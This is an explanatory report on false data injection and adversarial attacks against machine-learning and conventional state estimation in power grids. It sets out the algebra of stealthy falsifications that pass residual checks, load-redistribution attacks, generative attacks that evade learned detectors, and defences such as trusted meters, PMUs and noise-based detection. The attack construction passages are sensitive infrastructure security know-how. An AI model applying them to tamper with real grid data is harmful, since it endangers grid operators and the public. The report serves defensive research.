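# Adversarial data injection against AI-enabled power grid management, and CISA's guidance for operational technology

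## How a power grid is managed and where machine learning comes in

An electric power grid connects generators to customers through high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution networks. It stores little electricity compared with what flows through it, so operators have to match generation to consumption from second to second while keeping every line and transformer within its limits. They work from control rooms, largely through software. Their view of the grid depends on readings from substations, reports from power plants and neighbouring grids, and forecasts of weather and demand.

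False data injection is the deliberate alteration of the data fed to grid software so that it produces an incorrect picture of the grid or a wrong decision. The problem predates machine learning in the control room, but machine learning widens it. Trained models depend on data that mattered less before, such as weather feeds and archives of old readings, and small, well-chosen changes to their inputs can cause large errors.

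In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including standards for cybersecurity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal regulator, can make these standards legally binding, and NERC enforces them under FERC's oversight. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises utilities, but its guidance on AI is not binding on them.

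### The path of one measurement

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how OT systems are usually arranged when they are spread over a wide area, as in a power grid.

A hypothetical transmission line can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW) and is carrying 95. Sensors in the substation at one end measure its current and voltage. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small microprocessor-controlled device, gathers these readings and others from the site, including some from protective relays, which can open a circuit breaker on their own when a line has a problem. The readings then leave the substation by telephone line, cable, fibre, radio or satellite.

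The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects grid measurements and sends commands to field devices. Its control server polls these devices at set intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), shows the readings to operators and raises an alarm when one leaves its acceptable range. It also stores the readings in a historian, a database of past measurements. Engineers can later draw training data for machine learning models from databases like this.

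From SCADA the 95 MW passes to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates the state of the grid, checks its security and supports dispatch. The state estimator comes first. As NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) defines it, this program combines a model of the network with the incoming measurements and calculates the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus, a bus being a point where lines, generators or loads meet. The measurements are noisy and partly redundant, and the redundancy is useful: a test called bad-data detection can throw out a reading that disagrees too much with what the rest imply. (The equations come in the next section.)

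Other programs then start from this estimate. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of a line or a generator and predicts whether the remaining equipment would stay within its limits. Dispatch software looks for the cheapest set of generator outputs that will meet expected demand without overloading anything. Automatic generation control makes finer corrections based on the grid's frequency and the flows to neighbouring systems. The resulting commands, such as a new set point (target output) for a power plant, go back through SCADA to the field. If a 100 MW line is carrying 95 MW, the software should keep the output of the generators behind that line roughly unchanged.

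Now suppose the reading arrives as 70. The dispatch program calculates that the line has room for 30 MW more, when it really has room for only 5, and may increase the output of a cheap generator behind the line enough to push the true flow over the limit. Relays offer some protection because they act on local measurements, without instruction from the control centre. But when a relay trips the line, the line's load shifts onto other lines.

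An intruder could alter the number at many points on this route:

- in the sensor, relay or RTU, which affects a single site;
- on the communications link to the control centre;
- in the SCADA server or the historian, which hold readings from many sites at once;
- on the links between control centres, over which neighbouring operators exchange measured values, schedules and messages;
- in the network model, for instance by marking an open line as closed;
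- in the command on its way back to the field.

Weather feeds are a separate route for injecting false data, because they come from outside suppliers and never pass through a substation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, lists data from vendors and market participants among its archives. A utility can protect the connection that carries such data, but it has much less control over how the supplier produced them.

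Grid operators have a good deal of practice with missing data. NERC counted 220 reported failures of EMS functions from 2018 to 2020, of which 103 involved the state estimator or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none of the failures led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. This record is reassuring, but it bears only indirectly on false data. Staff soon notice when a state estimator stops and can telephone a neighbour or fall back on other displays, whereas false readings leave every screen working. NIST notes that SCADA systems also have a lot of built-in redundancy, but that this may not be enough against a malicious attack, presumably because someone who can change one copy of a reading can often change the other.

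### What machine learning can do at each stage

Forecasting is the most natural use of machine learning. Demand depends on temperature, time of day and people's habits, while wind and solar output depend on the weather. A model can learn these relationships from past data. ERCOT has built machine-learning tools that forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with a new forecast every hour. The tools average the output of several models, and a neural network adds another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

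A neural network can estimate the state of the grid more or less directly from measurements, while conventional software does so by repeated calculation. This is still mostly a research topic. ERCOT's ideas for related tasks are more modest. One is to have a model correct the output of its existing program for predicting inertia, the resistance that heavy spinning machines offer to sudden changes in frequency. Another is to speed up a slow optimisation that currently limits how many cases its staff can study in real time.

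Machine learning can also look for errors in the data. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to the dispatch program. Its rule-based checks were slow enough that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months, and it is developing a tool that combines statistical tests with learned models to find them sooner. As far as ERCOT reports, these were mistakes that nobody was trying to hide. Detection is harder for a learned detector, a model trained to tell falsified measurements from normal ones, because an attacker may try to make the false data look normal.

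Models could also advise operators. ERCOT thinks that large language models could sift sensor data during an emergency and recommend a response, such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system). In the most direct use, a model's output controls equipment. Much of the research on control concerns reinforcement-learning controllers, which learn what action to take in each grid state through trial and reward, usually in simulation. ERCOT's list of possible applications in the industry includes frequency and voltage control, battery management and restoring power after a blackout. These are possibilities, and the report later covers evidence of what grids actually run.

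Whether a model advises operators or controls equipment matters a great deal for security. If a model recommends lowering a plant's output because of a false reading, an operator can check another instrument, ring the plant, or reject the recommendation. If the model sends the set point itself, the equipment responds before anyone checks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) made a similar distinction in the guidance they published in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States and five allied countries. They distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through an organisation's normal process for approving changes, from active ones that directly influence control, where trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

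The distinction between advising and controlling is less clear in a control room than on paper. When dispatch software reads a demand forecast automatically, nobody reviews each number, so a wrong forecast can change what power plants do without any person having agreed to it. Whether a model only advises depends on whether a person with independent information checks its output before it affects the equipment, and the model's name (forecaster, adviser, controller) is a poor guide to that.

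CISA and ASD's ACSC place these uses on the Purdue model, a widely used map of industrial networks that runs from physical equipment at level 0 to business systems at level 5. The table adapts their version to a power grid.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, breakers and other equipment in contact with the physical process | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
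| 1: local controllers | RTUs and programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operator displays | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians and software that oversees a whole operation | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
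| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for office work; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The entry for level 1 means that some industrial controllers already run small models close to the equipment.

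A grid does not fit the model perfectly. The EMS covers hundreds of sites, so level 3 is only its nearest match. Weather data fit even less well, because they come from outside the organisation and can cross most of the model's boundaries before they feed into a dispatch decision at level 3.

### The vocabulary of attacks

False data injection does not require machine learning. For example, a reading of 70 MW from the line that carries 95 MW would also mislead a conventional EMS. The other terms come from research on attacks against trained models. NIST's (2025) taxonomy classifies these attacks partly by whether they happen during training or after the model is in use.

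Evasion means manipulating the inputs of a model already in use. The attacker applies an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to make the model err while keeping the input close to the original by some measure of distance. For example, if a model forecasts evening demand from temperature, an attacker could shift the temperatures it receives by a degree or so, always in the direction that lowers the forecast. No single temperature would look odd, but the operator would schedule too little generation for the evening peak.

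Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or update a model. Suppose a utility retrains its detector every month on readings from the historian, and an intruder plants records there that label a certain false pattern "normal". The detector is unaffected until the next retraining, after which it lets that pattern through. NIST also counts tampering with the model itself as poisoning, for instance when a supplier adds malicious code, so a utility that buys its models is at risk even if its own data is sound.

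Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. An attacker with a stolen copy of the demand forecaster, for example, can calculate which temperature readings move the forecast most. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the internals and might see only the weather data going in and the forecast coming out, and have to infer the rest from examples. White-box experiments are therefore closer to a worst case, and their results may overstate what an outsider could do.

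These labels overlap. Falsifying the measurements that reach a learned state estimator is both false data injection and evasion, and the term a paper uses often depends on whether its authors trained as power engineers or computer scientists.

### Why a falsified reading is not just another fault

Sensors fail all the time, and control rooms have long had ways of handling these failures. The same methods often work against attacks too, if the attacks are clumsy.

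The toy example can be extended with a second line. A generator produces 150 MW at a substation, and the two lines leaving it carry 95 MW and 55 MW. If the meter on the first line breaks and reads 70 MW, the readings no longer balance, because 150 MW enters the substation and only 125 MW appears to leave. The meter at the far end of the first line also still reads about 95 MW. Bad-data detection is designed for this case and will probably reject the broken meter's reading.

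An intruder who wants the operator to believe that the first line carries 70 MW can avoid this inconsistency by also reporting 80 MW on the second line, so that the sum is still 150 MW, and changing the readings at the far ends and beyond until they agree too. Each value is then plausible, and together they describe a possible state of the grid. Errors from a broken meter would fit together like this only by chance, but an attacker chooses them so that they do. Learned detectors face the same problem. A fault may happen to resemble normal operation, but an attacker can search for the false values that resemble it most closely.

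Engineers can estimate from experience how often meters fail and test whether their software copes with such errors. But those tests provide little evidence of safety against an attacker who looks for the rare combination of readings that the software handles badly. Similarly, a forecasting model can be accurate over years of ordinary weather and still make large errors on inputs chosen to cause them.

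To keep the false data consistent, however, the intruder has to control every reading that would reveal the attack, and each one may pass through a different device or link. A single measurement that reaches the control room by a route the intruder has not compromised can make the false data inconsistent. How many readings the intruder must change, and which ones an operator should protect first, depends on the state estimator's equations.

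## The mathematics of false measurements that pass the grid's checks

Bad-data detection can catch false readings only if they disagree with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that someone who knows the network can choose false readings that add no disagreement. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and much of the later research on false data in power grids builds on it.

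### State estimation as a fitting problem

In an alternating-current grid the voltage at every bus rises and falls many times a second. The phase angle of a bus measures how far its wave runs ahead of, or behind, the wave at a chosen reference bus. Active power, the part that does useful work, flows from buses that run ahead to buses that lag. For a line with little resistance, Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, give the flow from bus i to bus j as

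Pij = (Vi Vj / Xij) sin(θi − θj)

where V stands for voltage, θ for phase angle and X for the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Two simplifications make this linear. Voltages in a healthy grid stay close to their nominal value, which engineers set to 1, and the angle differences are usually small enough that the sine nearly equals the angle. That leaves

Pij = bij (θi − θj)

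where bij = 1/Xij is the line's susceptance. Engineers call this the DC model, which is confusing, since it still describes an alternating-current grid.

Now let z be the list of m readings, x the n unknown phase angles and e the meters' errors. Then

z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix with one row for each reading and one column for each angle. Its entries depend on which lines are in service, their susceptances and where the meters sit. The estimator looks for the angles x̂ that make the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings as small as possible in total, giving more weight to accurate meters. This is weighted least squares, and its solution is

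x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix holding the reciprocal of each meter's error variance.

The residual r = z − Hx̂ is the difference between the measurements and the values given by the best fit. Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the residual's norm ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator can therefore calculate the threshold from a tolerable false-alarm rate. After an alarm, the usual procedure is to remove the reading with the largest normalised residual and refit the rest, repeating until the test passes.

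### Why some falsifications leave no trace

Suppose an attacker adds a vector a to the readings, so that the control centre receives z + a. The non-zero entries of a belong to the meters that the attacker has altered. Suppose also that a = Hc for some vector c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

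which is the old residual. The estimate has moved by exactly c, and any test that uses only the residual gives the same result as before, whatever its threshold. The physical reason is that Hc is the change that honest meters would report if the phase angles really had moved by c.

Dán and Sandberg point out that power engineers had long known that residuals miss certain errors. Engineers had also developed methods for handling several bad readings that interact. Liu and colleagues observed that all these methods detect errors through the same residual, so a falsification of the form Hc defeats all of them.

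Any falsification can be split into a part of the form Hc, which changes the estimate but not the residual, and a remainder, which changes only the residual.

### A three-bus example

Three buses form a triangle, joined by lines of susceptance 10. Bus 1 is the reference, so θ1 = 0, and each line has one meter. In units of 100 MW, the readings depend on the two unknown angles as follows:

P12 = −10θ2, P13 = −10θ3, P23 = 10θ2 − 10θ3

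These three expressions are the rows of H. They imply that P12 + P23 = P13 in every possible state, so the flows from bus 1 to bus 2 and from bus 2 to bus 3 must add up to the direct flow from bus 1 to bus 3. The true flows are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and for simplicity the meters are noiseless.

| Readings | P12 | P13 | P23 | Estimated θ2 and θ3 | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.05, −0.10 | 0 |
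| P13 raised alone | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.06, −0.12 | 0.17 |
| P13 and P23 raised together | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.05, −0.13 | 0 |

When only P13 changes, the loop is out of balance by 0.3. With equal weights, the estimator spreads this evenly, leaving residuals of −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, whose norm is about 0.17. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on how much meter noise the operator assumes. If the assumed standard deviation is 0.02, the squared norm is 75 times the variance, far above the threshold of 6.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate. If it is 0.1, the squared norm is only 3 times the variance, and the false reading passes. Even when the alarm sounds, the operator can't tell from the residuals which reading is wrong, because all three are the same size.

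Raising P13 and P23 together by 0.3 corresponds to c = (0, −0.03). The loop balances, the residual is zero, and the estimator places bus 3's angle further behind than it is.

False readings that pass the residual test can still conflict with other facts about the grid. Bus 2 actually receives 0.5 and passes on 0.5, so it may be a switching station without customers or generators, but the false readings show it receiving 0.5 and sending out 0.8. They also show bus 1 generating 1.8, while its power plant reports 1.5. If the estimator used these facts too, they would be extra rows of H, and the attacker would have to satisfy them as well.

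### What the attacker needs

To use the theorem, an attacker must know H. In the journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe this as a strong requirement, because the grid's configuration changes with maintenance and outages, and information about it is normally available only in control centres. Operators can make H even harder to learn by deliberately changing line properties from time to time. The next section covers this approach, called moving-target defence.

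The attacker also needs write access to several meters at once. Liu and colleagues proved that a hidden falsification always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, whichever ones they are. In the triangle m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. The guarantee is weak for large networks. The IEEE 300-bus test system had 1,122 meters in their simulations, so the attacker would need more than 800. But an attacker who can choose which meters to alter often needs far fewer, and in most cases 10 were enough to put a chosen error into a single state variable. The angle of a bus directly affects only the flows on lines that meet there and the power entering or leaving the network at that bus and its neighbours, so most of the 1,122 readings could stay as they were. Judging how often real intruders gain such access requires evidence from working grids.

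For the same reason, an attacker may not need the whole H matrix. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019) proved in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* that knowledge of one section of the grid can suffice, and illustrated the result on the IEEE 14-bus system.

The third assumption is that the model is linear. Under the full alternating-current equations, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function that also covers voltages and reactive power, which oscillates between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. The attack still works in principle, because readings equal to h(x + c) + e fit the false state x + c as well as the original readings fit x. But the attacker can no longer add a fixed Hc, because the right changes depend on the grid's current state. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*,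 the attacker therefore first runs a local state estimation on the part of the grid under attack.

An attacker might ignore this and use the linear formula anyway. In the triangle, with voltages fixed at 1, the sine equation gives a flow of 1.296 for an angle of 0.13, where the linear one gives 1.3. Meter noise would hide a gap that small. But the gap grows with the size of the shift, and the linear formula omits reactive power. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) concludes that an alternating-current estimator will detect linear falsifications if they are too large. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) found in simulation that linear falsifications often pass anyway. In one setting, the residual test detected them with a probability of only 0.2. The two results are compatible because the first concerns large shifts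 and the second measures how often moderate ones pass.

An attacker who has only partial knowledge of the grid and faces nonlinear equations is no longer mathematically guaranteed to pass the checks, but can still pass them with some probability. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker without a network model against an alternating-current estimator on 300 buses. The falsified data passed two standard residual tests about 83% and 86% of the time. Success was far from certain, but an operator could hardly rely on either test.

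### From a false state to a wrong dispatch

A wrong estimate does harm only when a person or program acts on it. Researchers have studied load redistribution most as a way to cause this harm. The attacker leaves total demand unchanged but makes some of it appear to have moved from one bus to another, so the dispatch program adjusts the generators to match the false loads.

The triangle can show this with different numbers. Customers at buses 2 and 3 use 150 MW each. Bus 1 has a cheap generator and bus 3 an expensive one. Line 1–3 can carry 145 MW, and the other lines have spare capacity. Because the lines are equal, line 1–3 carries two-thirds of the power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 and one-third of the power sent from bus 1 to bus 2, which travels through bus 3. If the cheap generator supplied all 300 MW, line 1–3 would carry 100 + 50 = 150 MW. The dispatch program therefore runs the expensive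 generator at 7.5 MW, which reduces the flow to 145 MW.

An intruder now alters the readings so that bus 2 seems to use 165 MW and bus 3 seems to use 135 MW. The total is still 300 MW, both generators' outputs match their meters, and line 1–3 appears to carry 140 MW. The dispatch program shuts down the expensive generator after calculating that the line's flow will rise to 145 MW. The flow actually rises to 150 MW, but the operator's screen will still show 145 MW if the intruder keeps falsifying the readings.

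The falsified loads have to look reasonable. *A Detection Mechanism Against Load-Redistribution Attacks in Smart Grids* (2019) lists three conditions: the total load must not change, buses without customers or generators must not appear to have any, and each load must stay within some percentage of its short-term forecast. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) cites some studies that allowed deviations of up to 50% and others that allowed only 20%. The choice matters a lot because a higher limit lets the attacker do more. The same survey lists the possible effects as uneconomic dispatch, unnecessary load shedding, and overloaded lines that trip.

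Overloads are harder to cause in large grids than in the triangle because large grids normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line or generator. In the triangle, losing line 1–2 would force all of bus 1's generation onto line 1–3. If line 1–3 could briefly carry 160 MW, the dispatch program would have to limit the cheap generator to 160 MW, and the line would normally carry only about 57 MW. Moving 15 MW of apparent load could not then overload it.

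Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested this on an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. Earlier studies had mostly assumed a simplified dispatch program that ignores contingencies. An attack designed on that assumption should have overloaded a transformer carrying about 77% of its rating at peak demand. When the simulated control room used contingency analysis and a fuller dispatch program, the real flow did not change. The transformer was not limiting the dispatch, so making it look less loaded had no effect.

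They then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch software, including its reserve rules and emergency ratings. Even this attacker could not overload a line in normal operation, but could create a state in which losing another line would cause an overload. To do damage, the attacker would have to control readings across a large part of the grid and physically cause that loss.

Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021) simulated such a case in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*. The simulated control room showed a secure grid when the loss of another line could have caused any of five violations, the worst at 112.2% of a line's limit. They add that the protection is a by-product of reliability rules not designed against attackers. The protection also concerns overloads, but an attack can make dispatch more expensive without overloading anything.

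The same platform includes a detector that compares the estimated loads of small groups of neighbouring buses with past combinations, and raises an alarm if even the closest one differs greatly. It caught nearly every attack that would have caused a significant overload. Unlike the residual test, it checks whether the loads are normal, but it relies on genuine historical loads, so poisoned records would weaken it. *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool* (Kaviani and Hedman, 2020) describes software that, besides raising an alarm, estimates the probable true loads and adds limits on the corresponding line flows to the dispatch program, so that the grid can keep running safely while staff investigate.

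### Trusted meters

A more direct defence is to make some readings impossible to falsify. Suppose the operator of the first triangle can fully trust the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3. The first two entries of a must then be zero. These entries equal −10c2 and −10c3, so c is also zero, and an intruder cannot shift the estimate without being detected. The intruder can still falsify P23, but this breaks the loop balance. If the operator could trust only P12, θ2 would be protected, but bus 3 would still be exposed to the falsification shown in the table.

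*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that, under the linear model, it is necessary and sufficient to protect a basic set of measurements, meaning a set just large enough to determine the whole state. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, note that this takes one meter for each unknown state variable, which could mean several hundred meters. They extended the rule to partial protection: a chosen group of state variables is safe exactly when the trusted meters alone are enough to determine it. An operator can start with the most important substations and add others later. Finding the cheapest set of meters to protect is computationally hard. Their exact method might need days on a 300-bus system, but an approximate one took seconds and came close to the best answer. The order in which meters are protected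 matters because trusted meters in badly chosen places can leave most of the state exposed.

Dán and Sandberg count devices instead of individual readings, which makes the task look more manageable. If one RTU at bus 1 reports both P12 and P13, securing that RTU protects the whole triangle. They found that larger networks can need far fewer secured RTUs than they have state variables. At a minimum, each substation must be secured or have a secured neighbour. Otherwise an attacker could shift the substation's angle by altering only the readings from it and its neighbours.

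Another option is the phasor measurement unit (PMU), which measures a bus's phase angle directly against a satellite clock. A trusted PMU at bus 3 would give a reliable value for θ3 and expose the falsification in the table. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes fast methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to place secure PMUs.

All of this assumes that trusted measurements cannot be compromised. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, call absolute protection a very strong assumption, and instead let the difficulty of compromising a meter depend on how much the operator spends on protecting it. Their objection seems right, since encryption, for example, protects a reading on its way to the control centre, but not from someone who has tampered with the sensor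 or already controls the SCADA server.

### What a trained model changes

A learned state estimator replaces the fitting calculation with a trained function f that turns readings directly into a state, x̂ = f(z). It returns an answer even for readings that no real grid could produce, and it may have no residual test, because its calculation does not require one. An operator can add a test by substituting the estimated state into the network equations and comparing the result with the readings. But the model's approximation errors will leave a residual even on untampered readings, so the threshold may have to be higher.

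A small falsification a shifts the output of f by roughly Ja, where J is the matrix of the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each output responds to each reading. For the conventional linear estimator, this matrix is (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW. It is the same in every grid state, anyone with the network data can calculate it, and it gives no weight to the part of a falsification that shows in the residual. Training does not guarantee any of these properties for f. The gradients of f vary from one state to the next, and because nearly all the training data satisfy the network equations, the model's response to readings that violate them is largely a matter of chance. An attacker who knows the gradients can look for the small changes that move the output most.

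*Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) formally relates attacks on learned detectors to classical injection. It uses the matrix B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I, for which Ba = 0 exactly when a has the form Hc. Suppose the falsification a passes the residual test, but a trained detector recognises it from statistical patterns. The attacker then adds a perturbation v to change the detector's output. The sum must still pass the residual test, so B(a + v) = 0. Since Ba = 0, it follows that Bv = 0.

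| | Classical injection | Perturbation of an image | Perturbation against a learned grid detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Move the estimated state by c | Change the label a classifier gives | Make false readings pass as normal |
| Constraint | a = Hc | ‖v‖ at most some small ε | B(a + v) = 0 |
| Inputs the attacker can change | Only compromised meters | Usually every pixel | Only compromised meters |
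| Limit on size | Plausible loads | The picture must look the same to a person | Plausible loads |
| Knowledge, in the white-box case | H | The model's gradients | H and the model's gradients |

Research on images usually confines v to a small ball around the original input. In the triangle, the falsifications that pass the residual test are the changes with a12 + a23 = a13, which form a plane. Almost every point of a small ball lies off that plane, so the residual test could expose many of those changes if the meters were accurate enough. The plane also extends far outside the ball, so large falsifications can pass. The one in the table has a norm of 0.42 and leaves no residual, although the smaller falsification left a residual of 0.17.

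Grid physics rules out most of the false measurements an attacker could inject, but the rest are hard to defend against. Some defences for image classifiers assume that manipulated inputs differ statistically from normal ones and train a second model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for grid data because manipulated readings obey the same physical constraints as normal ones. They propose adding random padding to the detector's input, both in training and in use, and report that this greatly reduced the attacks' success on the IEEE 118-bus system with little loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

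### Why certified bounds are hard to carry over

A certified robustness bound is a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by no more than a given distance cannot alter a model's output, or cannot move it by more than a stated amount. This guarantee makes sense for images, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat when each pixel changes only slightly, so the label should stay the same.

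A state estimator's output, however, is supposed to change when the readings do. If buses 1 and 2 each generated 30 MW more and bus 3 used 60 MW more, accurate meters in the first triangle would report 0.5, 1.3 and 0.8, the same readings as in the last row of the table. A model guaranteed to keep its output nearly constant over that distance would miss this real change, and a model that follows the real change will also follow the false one. Better training cannot resolve this, because the same three readings fit both a real change and an attack. Telling them apart requires further information, such as a trusted meter, the recent history or a load forecast.

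Distance is also a poor measure of what an attacker can do. A certified ball is too small to include large falsifications that obey the network equations, and much of it covers changes that the residual test would catch anyway. Which falsifications fall inside the ball also depends on how the megawatt readings are scaled relative to the voltage readings. When an operator switches a line out of service, H changes, and so does the set of hidden falsifications.

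A more useful guarantee would cover every falsification that alters only certain meters' readings, satisfies the network equations and keeps each load within a stated margin of its forecast. This is manageable to calculate for a linear estimator. In the dispatch example, a margin of 10% limits the apparent shift of load to 15 MW and the hidden error on line 1–3 to 5 MW, so an operator who kept 5 MW of that line's capacity in reserve would be safe from this kind of attack. A neural network's error is harder to bound because the permitted falsifications can be large, and the model's gradients can vary widely across them. The alternating-current equations also make the set of permitted falsifications curved. Any bound would still depend on the forecast, which an intruder may be able to falsify too.

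## Simulated attacks on learned state estimators and attack detectors

Most simulated attacks on trained models used in control rooms target either a model that estimates the state of the grid or one that detects falsified measurements. The simulations usually run on IEEE test systems. Researchers generate the measurements themselves, so they know which ones are false.

### Neural networks that estimate the state

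Liu and Shu (2019) simulated attacks on a neural network that estimated the state of test systems with 9, 14 and 30 buses. They found false readings that made its estimates less accurate without triggering bad-data detection. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023, 2024) studied the same problem in local distribution networks.

Learned estimators suit distribution networks because these networks usually have few meters. If there are fewer readings than unknowns, least squares has no unique answer, but a model trained on past data can still estimate the state. Having few meters also leaves the operator with little to check the readings against. In the three-bus triangle, an operator with three meters can test whether the flows around the loop balance. With only two meters, any pair of readings fits some state exactly, so the residual is always zero. An attacker can then pass the residual test without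 knowing anything about the network, and only has to keep the estimated state plausible.

### Detectors and the attacks they have not seen

A learned detector turns a set of readings into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Its designer usually runs it on normal data and sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms, often 5%.

Detectors of this kind can do very well against the classical falsifications of Liu, Ning and Reiter. Those leave no trace in the residual, but they can push the readings away from the grid's usual patterns, and a model can learn to spot that from examples. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, trained three types of detector on classical attacks against simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. All of them reached an F1 score of at least 0.96. (F1 combines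 the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and its maximum is 1.)

Attackers can also use generative models, which learn the patterns in past readings and produce new readings that resemble them. An attacker with a stolen archive of readings may therefore not need a map of the network. According to Liu, Wu and Liu, the first attacks of this kind used linear models of grids with 5 to 30 buses. In one 2021 study, only about 55% of the generated readings passed the residual test without further refinement. Later attacks worked under the full alternating-current equations on grids of up to 118 buses.

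Liu, Wu and Liu tested their detectors on data from three recent generators. The neural-network detector scored 0 on all three, while a detector built from decision trees did better, scoring between 0.52 and 0.69. A detector that almost always recognises one kind of attack can therefore be nearly useless against another.

### A generative attack on the 300-bus system

Islam and colleagues trained ten detectors on labelled examples of eight attacks, including a new one they proposed. The detectors still missed the new attack 84% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the next most evasive attack. The new attack also passed the conventional residual tests more than 80% of the time.

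The simulated grid had 300 buses but sensors on only 87 of them, whereas many earlier studies had assumed a meter at every bus. The attacker could read and alter only the compromised sensors. It had an archive of their past readings, but no network map, line data, or access to the estimator or the detectors. The generative model learned from the archive roughly how power and voltage move together, which kept its false readings approximately consistent with the physics.

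| Compromised sensors, out of 87 | 9 | 26 | 52 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that escaped the learned detectors | 82% | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| Share that escaped the largest-normalised-residual test | 81% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Errors in estimated bus loads, added up, as a share of demand | 16% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

An attacker who controlled only nine of the 87 sensors evaded detection most of the time. One with all 87 could distort the estimated grid state more but evaded the learned detectors less often, perhaps because larger distortions are easier to spot.

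The three best detectors also received a measure of how well the readings satisfied the alternating-current equations. This input greatly improved detection of cruder attacks. An ordinary graph neural network, which accounts for how the buses connect, missed about 90% of random changes, while its physics-informed version missed about 5%. But the strongest physics-informed detector still missed 74% of the new attacks. Across all ten detectors, an attacked sample had about a 59% chance of scoring higher than a normal one, compared with 50% for guessing.

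The errors in the estimated loads averaged 22% of demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. That figure counts each misplaced megawatt twice, at the bus that seems to lose it and at the bus that seems to gain it, so the attack moved roughly 2 gigawatts of apparent load. The error in the total averaged only about 15 megawatts in each direction, so an operator who checked only total demand would notice nothing.

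It is unclear whether this would do physical harm, because Islam and colleagues did not simulate the dispatch that would follow. Chu and colleagues' work on the N-1 rule suggests that even a badly distorted picture of the grid need not overload a line. The ten detectors also did not include Chu and colleagues' check on the loads of neighbouring buses, which was designed for this pattern and might have caught more. The results come from a single test system and one year of demand.

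### Generated readings that are too clean

Every real meter adds some random noise to its readings. A generative model cannot predict this noise, so a model trained to keep its average error small does best by leaving the noise out. Liu, Wu and Liu argue that its output therefore fits the network equations more closely than real readings do, and they use this difference to detect generated readings.

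Conventional bad-data detection flags only residuals that are too large. The paper's test uses the same statistic, the weighted sum of squared residuals, but also raises an alarm when it is too small. The test needs only normal data to set the two thresholds, not examples of attacks.

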